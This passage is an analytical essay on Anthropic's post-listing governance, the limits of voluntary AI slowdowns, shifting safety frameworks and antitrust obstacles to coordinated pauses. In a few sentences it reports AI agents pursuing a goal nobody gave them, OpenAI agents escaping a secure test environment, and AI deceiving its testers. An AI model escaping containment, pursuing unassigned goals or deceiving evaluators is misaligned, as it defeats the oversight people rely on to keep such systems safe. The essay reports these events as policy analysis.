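The founders hold about a tenth of the company's value but more than half of its general votes. At the listing price of $83, each founder's shares were worth almost $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens their personal motive for profit. However, a founder who wants to fund good causes still benefits from a higher share price, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

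The founders did not have this power when Anthropic created the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the arrangement before the listing. Existing investors therefore had a say, and new ones could read the terms before buying, but people outside the company who had relied on the 2023 design had no such opportunity.

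The change also affected the seat that Anthropic had given investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board just before the prospectus. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, mostly investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Since the listing, the founders' share decides the elections for all three seats.

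The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth board seat it fills had been empty since Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned in May 2026.

### Replacing a director the trust elected

If the trustees conclude that one of their directors is ignoring safety, they can generally remove that director and elect another without asking shareholders, managers or the rest of the board. This applies to three of their four seats.

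The prospectus calls the director in the fourth seat "designated." If the trustees want to fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and refer the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The trustees can remove the designated director for misconduct without this vote.

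Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Amodei, a founder and senior manager, therefore helps decide whether one of the trust's choices needs the staff's approval.

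The trustees fully control three seats and the founders control three, so the seventh director, known as the designated director, can decide a dispute between them. Employees can refuse the trustees' candidate or keep the current director, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they can choose someone else. A refusal could leave the seat empty, and the board might then split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the listed company kept that rule, an empty seat would favour the founders.

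Employees are in some ways a sensible group to consult. They know the company far better than the trustees do, and many joined because they care about safety. But they work for the managers the trust is supposed to check, and many own stock. A secret ballot would make it easier for them to support trustees who had angered the chief executive.

### Removing the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, because that decision belongs to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If all seven directors vote and a simple majority decides, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. He would keep his board seat, because the founders' share controls it.

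With one seat empty, the board of October 2026 has the trust's three directors on one side and both Amodeis and Razavi on the other. If each side voted together, a motion to remove Dario Amodei would fail by three votes to three. The old tie-breaking rule would not let him decide a matter in which he had a conflict, but he would not need it to keep his job. If he abstained, the trust's directors could win by three votes to two.

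Public benefit corporation law gives those directors wide discretion, and they might well disagree with the trustees. Trustees who wanted a different chief executive would first try persuasion. If that failed, they could freely replace three directors but would still need a fourth vote. If the designated director did not already agree with them, the nominating committee could refer that director's replacement to the employees.

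In a full confrontation between the trustees and the founders, the staff might decide who prevailed. Employees had the same influence at OpenAI in November 2023, when their letter helped to bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's arrangement is better in one respect, because a formal vote could test the staff's support before anyone dismissed the chief executive. But employees who disliked the result could still leave, so trustees who won narrowly could lose many of the researchers they needed.

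### Stopping a model's release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trust can stop the release of a model only indirectly. Managers decide when a model is ready, the board can overrule them, and the trustees can choose most of the board.

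At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. The committee gives them an obvious place to question managers about a release, and it is probably the trust's most useful channel of influence. However, neither man is known mainly for work on AI safety, and both have had demanding careers elsewhere. They will depend on Anthropic's staff for technical advice.

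Suppose managers want to launch the model in the earlier example, with its 1% chance of disaster. To intervene, the trustees would first have to learn about the danger. Their stock entitles them to advance notice of certain major actions, and *loops* gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This right might not cover an ordinary release, which lets customers use a model without transferring it to them.

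If the trustees did find out, they could urge the directors to delay the launch. Directors who refused would be acting lawfully as long as they had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The trustees could then replace some of them, but they would have to find candidates willing to serve and able to understand the evidence quickly. The launch might happen before the new directors could meet.

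OpenAI's nonprofit has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, since none of the four sits on the company's board, while nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. Anthropic could easily combine the two advantages by giving its trustees the right to see safety assessments before a release and to delay a launch for a few weeks while the board reconsiders.

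Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who object to a delay, but not from all commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, roughly six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Anthropic must keep earning or raising money to meet them.

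Anthropic's suppliers matter too. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's observation that much of Anthropic's computing power comes from customers that also compete with it. Amazon and Google's Class N stock carries no general voting rights, but both companies sell computing power to Anthropic. Microsoft had limited formal power at OpenAI in 2023, but its ability to supply computers and jobs helped defeat the board.

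### The arithmetic of the failsafe

The trust also depends on shareholders not using the failsafe. Reports before the listing put the required majority at 85% of shareholder votes. The listing made this number harder to interpret, because it gave a single share 50.1% of the general votes. If the 85% threshold still applies and the founders' share counts towards it, everyone else has at most 49.9%, so the founders can protect the trust on their own. If they want to weaken or remove it, they need this proportion of the Class A votes:

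(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 = 70%.

The founders' own Class A shares make the task slightly easier. If the founders hold a tenth of the Class A votes, they would need about 67% of the remaining votes.

The result is quite different if the threshold counts only Class A votes. The table shows both cases, again assuming the founders hold a tenth of the Class A votes.

| Which votes count | Other holders' votes needed if founders oppose removal | Other holders' votes needed if founders support it |
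|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | Removal is impossible | 67% |
| Class A only | 94% | 83% |

The founders probably hold more than a tenth of the Class A votes, since Class N shares do not vote. If Class N made up a third of all the stock, the founders would hold almost 15% of the Class A votes. They would then nearly have a veto even if their special share did not count.

Under the founders' deadlock rule, their special share would follow the Class A vote if four of them could not agree, and removal would again require 85% of Class A. The trust is therefore safest from shareholders when the founders support it or are divided. If the founders unite against it, the threshold could fall to about 70% of Class A.

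Before the listing, people on online forums often worried that large investors such as Amazon and Google might together overrule the trust, or that an activist fund might buy enough stock to do so. Non-voting shares and the founders' majority make both much less likely. As discussed earlier, investors have most reason to remove guardians when a launch is profitable for the company but bad for society. That danger now depends more on the founders. Their stakes give them some of the same financial incentives as other investors, though their stated commitment to safety may counter those incentives.

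It is also unclear where the failsafe is written down. *loops* examined the company's September 2026 certificate of incorporation and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock. So the failsafe was presumably in the trust's agreement, which was not public.

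The prospectus says the Class T share could end or pass to someone else, because Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters reports that even if a new holder were not bound by the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. This protection is limited, because those provisions allow directors to put the public first, but a new holder could choose directors who would rather not.

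### What the trustees have done

The trustees' clearest achievement is choosing directors. Kreps joined the board in 2024, Hastings in 2025, and Liddell and Narasimhan in early 2026. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but *loops* concludes by elimination that the trust must have. Narasimhan's arrival in April 2026 gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats for the first time, within the promised four years. That majority lasted only a few weeks because Kreps left the following month.

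The seat was still empty in late October. A careful search for a director just before a huge stock market listing may well take five months, particularly if many candidates have business ties to AI companies. But the trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board, and it did not fully use that power while Anthropic rewrote its charter and gave the founders their new votes.

The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did first offer Mythos only to selected organisations, but its managers had strong reasons of their own to be cautious. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed anything without knowing what the managers had planned before they received it. The evidence for the OpenAI committee's influence is somewhat better, because its chair testified to two formal requests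 for a delay.

No public record shows the trustees forcing Anthropic to do something its managers opposed. The trustees may be too weak or too friendly with the managers. Or managers may consult them early and avoid proposals they would reject, in which case the trust would be working well but leaving little evidence. Minutes, or even a short yearly account of the trustees' advice and the company's responses, would help distinguish these explanations.

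Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Those who have left include Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation.

The other three trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Half of the sitting trustees had therefore served less than six months when Anthropic listed.

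Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This fairly describes the current trustees, even though the prospectus lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise they should have. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs advises the US government on scientific aspects of national security. Both have experience that would be useful in an emergency. But trustees who had spent years studying how AI systems deceive their testers would be better able to notice when a reassuring safety report was wrong. The vacant place gave the trust an easy way to add such a person.

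### Who checks the trust

The public has less information about the trust than about OpenAI's restructuring agreements. In early October 2026, *loops* wrote that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The trust agreement presumably contains the failsafe and the full rules for choosing trustees, and the voting agreement might require the trust to elect directors in certain ways. An investors' rights agreement, which may have given Razavi's seat extra powers, was also private. *loops* called for Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements immediately, but said the listing might soon make them public.

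The right to enforce the trust is also narrow. The trust agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. These are mostly the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. A company that benefited from the trustees' failure to protect the public would have little reason to sue them, but it would have good reason to sue if they were too strict.

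The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from the company but also means they answer mainly to one another. Their one-year terms are a check only if trustees are willing to refuse a colleague another year. Several people have left the trust since 2023, but Anthropic has not published any vote on a trustee's re-election.

### Does the trust have real power?

Public benefit corporation law lets a board consider humanity's interests, but stockholders still elect the directors and could replace them for giving up profit. Anthropic tried to solve this by creating "a different kind of stockholder", a trust whose trustees can vote but have no money at stake. The trust's designers argue that a director elected by these trustees can refuse a profitable launch without worrying about being voted out.

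Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on extreme events. One example it gave was ensuring that the company's leaders had good reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models against attacks by national governments, instead of trying above all to be first to market. The trust's designers called it a modest experiment and did not recommend that others copy it yet. They justified the failsafe by saying that an untested design might need correction.

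Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule it, Anthropic had kept the details private, and the company had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. He later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and learned the voting thresholds, but it was still unclear who owned enough stock to meet them.

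The listing partly resolves this doubt, because outside investors have too few votes to remove the trust if the founders' shares count in the vote and the founders protect it. But Stein-Perlman's broader challenge remains, because the trustees have never publicly won a dispute with the founders.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they keep their special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The designated seat makes this reading reasonable. If the trustees wanted to change the majority on the board and the founders objected, the employees could deny the trustees the vote they needed.

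In some situations, however, "overrule" is too strong a word. The founders cannot remove directors whom the trust has already elected, and the employees' vote matters only when the trustees try to change the designated seat. If all four trust directors were in place and agreed that a launch was too dangerous, they could stop it by four votes to three, despite the founders' 50.1% of general votes. It is therefore important that the trustees choose independent directors before a dispute begins and do not leave seats vacant for long.

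The founders' control may also benefit the public while they remain careful. It lets managers accept losses that ordinary shareholders might resist, such as the delay to Anthropic's next training run that Dario Amodei announced 11 days after the listing. According to Reuters, the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But their decisions are also the ones that most need checking. The trust works best when the founders agree with it, so it offers limited protection if they come to believe that humanity's interest requires them to move faster.

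When the founders leave and their special share expires, Class A holders will fill the three board seats that the trust does not. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower and harder. The trust's share does not expire, and its four directors will still be a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If so, up to five trustees, whom neither the public nor ordinary shareholders elect, will have more say than anyone else over who leads the company.

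## Do voluntary limits hold when rivals do not share them?

If Anthropic's trustees and founders agreed that a model was too dangerous to launch and the company held it back, a competitor could still launch a similar one. Amodei estimates that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even perfect governance inside one company may protect the public only briefly.

### The cost of holding back alone

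In the earlier launch example, a company expected to gain $5 billion from a launch that would leave society as a whole $40 billion worse off on average. Now add a rival with a 90% chance of launching an equally risky model if the company declines. Holding back saves society only a tenth as much as before:

10% × $40 billion = $4 billion.

The company still gives up its whole expected gain of $5 billion.

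Directors who cared only about the public would still decline to launch, but they might change their minds if they thought the rival was more careless. If the rival's model had a 1.5% chance of disaster, launching it would cost society an expected $65 billion. Declining would then cost society 90% of that, or $58.5 billion, compared with $40 billion if the company launched its own model. Launching costs society less than declining once the rival's risk exceeds about 1.09%, so a company that thinks it is only slightly more careful than its competitor can conclude that the responsible choice is to launch.

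This reasoning assumes that launching first keeps the rival's model off the market. A rival a month behind will usually launch anyway, so the public faces both models. How much risk the second model adds depends on the type of danger. If a public model can already help anybody build a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds fairly little risk. But if the danger is that a company will lose control of its own model, each new model adds a separate risk, and a company that holds back removes the risk from its own model whatever its rivals do.

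A company can also easily believe that its rivals are more careless. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each company may think itself the most careful and therefore keep going. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does. OpenAI's staff could make the same argument about their own company.

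In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had appealed to all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, but Felstead notes that none did.

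### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

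*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

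Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this gives the world. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. As a share of the 42 days, that is:

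2 ÷ 42 = 5%, and 3 ÷ 42 = 7%.

The next model may well arrive several weeks late, but the date when AI becomes dangerous depends on the whole research process, most of which continues.

A second measure may achieve more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland made the other estimates in this table.

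| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects accumulate, while the pretraining delay happens once. But during the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates assume that companies keep the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has called its 14-day version an experiment. These figures come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

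The estimate of two to three days also leaves out part of the benefit, because it covers only when dangerous AI arrives, not whether Anthropic's next model will be better aligned or harder to steal. Those improvements could reduce the risk from Anthropic's own systems even if OpenAI and Google change nothing. The delay therefore does little to slow the industry, but it may be quite useful for making one company's model safer.

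Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The $14.57 rise added roughly $250 billion to the value of the company, which has about 17 billion shares. The report gives no cause for the rise, and the announcement may have had little to do with it. Still, it is some evidence that investors will not always penalise a short delay. A delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's biggest customers would be a harder test of their patience.

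Outsiders also have trouble checking how much the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Independent evaluators inside the company would be a better check, and Anthropic had already begun to allow this by letting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That faster pace makes a six-week delay a bigger sacrifice for the company and more valuable to the public.

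### What Anthropic will do only if others join

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that a similar but more capable group might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can learn much more from current models.

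The essay proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own, giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic did not offer to take the second or third step alone, and could not have, because both depend on other parties.

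In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company would mainly "change who the front-runner is". A credible agreement would need several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers such an agreement harder to police than an arms treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

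In November, Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He estimated that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, which leaves room for only a limited slowdown by the United States alone.

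Some critics doubt that the conditional offer is sincere. According to Outlook Business's *anthropic says ai can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a rhetorical move ahead of the stock-market listing and argued that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. The November delay counts somewhat against this, since Anthropic announced it after selling its shares. But the delay does not show that the company would accept a real pause, because its rivals have not met the conditions.

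Others accept that Anthropic is sincere but think it offers far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down slightly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the negotiations failed, he would resume at the slowest pace that kept the United States ahead.

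These critics disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If it takes a year or two, a modest national slowdown could work. If it takes many years, the American lead over China is too short, and no single company or country can solve the problem. In either case, Anthropic will do much less on its own than it wants everyone to do. Its own waiting period is 23% as long as the shortest one it wants in law (14 ÷ 60).

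### Can one company's example move the rest?

The strongest reply to the collective-action argument is that rivals respond to one another. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure.

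The spread of safety frameworks supports him to some extent. Anthropic published the first from a leading AI company in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish one. California and the European Union have since required frameworks by law from the largest developers. The voluntary practice of a few companies helped lawmakers see what they could reasonably require of every large developer.

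The use of outside evaluators may be following a similar pattern. Anthropic committed to using them in September 2026. An agreement promoted by the White House then recommended similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI began its own programme in November. Anthropic's example may have contributed, but the sequence does not prove that it did, because OpenAI also had strong reasons to act after the Hugging Face attack.

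Companies most readily copy practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. Publishing a framework costs little compared with a training run, and job candidates can easily ask about it. A six-week delay in a close race is a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic announced its delay only days ago, so it is too early to tell whether any rival will match it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection. Amodei accepts that his strategy works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's lead pulls rivals towards both better safety practices and faster development. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate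 how much recruits care about it.

Amodei could reply that the race would continue without Anthropic, but its safety practices might be lost. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe an AI industry in which Anthropic was never founded. His argument is strongest for practices that add safety without slowing anyone down.

A company that limits itself can also influence politics by example. In the online discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant argues that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability, shows that a company can change a lot in politics. Another doubts that a pause over vague concerns would send the same signal if the company restarted without having made much progress. The second participant has a good point, because Mythos posed a specific danger that officials could understand, while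 a six-week delay for better alignment gives them nothing as specific to act on.

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed some form of outside oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to leading models and markets. The three proposals make legislation easier, because lawmakers can point out that the companies asked for oversight. But they differ on whether the government should have the final say, so each company can support regulation in principle while opposing a particular bill.

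### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Several studies have scored companies on their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

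A low score in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or kept it without telling anyone. Secrecy about security is sometimes sensible, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their models, but the public could not check whether they had kept their promise to the president.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' voluntary frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best element of every competitor's framework would have reached only 52%. This suggests a limit to the Race to the Top, since companies that matched the best of their rivals would still fall well short of what other industries expect.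 Defenders of the frameworks could fairly object that some of the criteria suit mature technologies better than AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* combines disclosure, policy and behaviour. For the edition of December 2025, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. On the scale of American grade averages, where an A counts as 4.0, the leading companies scored as follows:

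| Company | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |

The other five companies received grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the grades depend on the experts' judgement, so the exact grades deserve less weight than the order of the companies and the gap between the top three and the rest. Voluntary restraint seems to vary widely between companies, and the public faces the risks from all of them.

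### How the safety frameworks changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can change a voluntary commitment. The first version sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. Later versions gave rivals' behaviour a larger role.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
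|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | Almost none, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's reckless development |
| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | If it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic no longer promised to pause alone |

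To use the exception in the 2024 version, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, shortly before first applying its third-level safeguards, Anthropic narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. This collective-action argument may be correct, but the problem was already obvious when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. People who joined or trusted the company because of that promise had no say in the change.

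Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, so dropping the promise did not end the company's restraint. But outsiders now mostly have to rely on its leaders' judgement about the size of the danger and the company's position in the race. Under the first version, they could in principle compare a model's test results with the rules and object if Anthropic went ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has moved in a similar direction. The first version, published in December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead set "high" and "critical" thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical threshold also needs them during development.

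That version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless competitor can lead several others to weaken theirs.

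OpenAI has since written a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws that require large developers to publish their safety policies. The Preparedness Framework remains the broader statement of how the company means to handle dangerous capabilities. Having two documents may simply be good legal drafting, since a statute requires particular information and a company's own policy can cover more. But a promise made only in the broader document is probably easier to withdraw. A company that can be penalised for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less in it, so a law that enforces companies' promises also needs to set a minimum for them.

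### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Companies could solve this collective action problem by agreeing to the same limits, but in the United States such an agreement may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, such as deals to restrict output. A joint pause in developing new models looks much like such a deal.

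Felstead explains that the legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would then pause similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, higher if the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and highest if they sign a binding agreement with each other. The promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective are therefore also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

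Safety is not a reliable defence against antitrust claims either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous work, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not part of any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who could sue even if the federal government promised leniency.

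Companies soon faced a lawsuit of this kind. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They hope to represent paying users nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. Amodei published his first essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

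The publicly reported evidence for an agreement looks fairly weak. Executives who express the same opinion have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. If a friendly public reply to an essay can lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will be even more nervous about a private meeting to set the length of a pause.

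According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a supposedly secure test environment. Such pauses are lawful, but they leave rivals free to continue.

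Amodei had anticipated the legal difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which he wanted officials to mediate "or at least enable." Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both have a point, since companies can share test results or improve their own safeguards with relatively little legal risk, but a binding limit on the pace of development would probably need government protection.

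There are good reasons to keep any waiver narrow. A limit on everyone's progress also protects whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed one. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or set standards that small competitors cannot afford. Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on safety cooperation.

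Guidance could explain which kinds of cooperation regulators would tolerate, and the federal antitrust agencies had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' suit. The solution Felstead considers cleanest, though least likely in the near term, is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. The rule would also change the calculation in the launch example, because a company that held back would no longer expect an American rival to launch the same model a month later.

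## What do binding AI laws require, and how are they enforced?

Binding regulation of the most capable AI models comes mainly from California, New York and the European Union. Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to stop at a given threshold.

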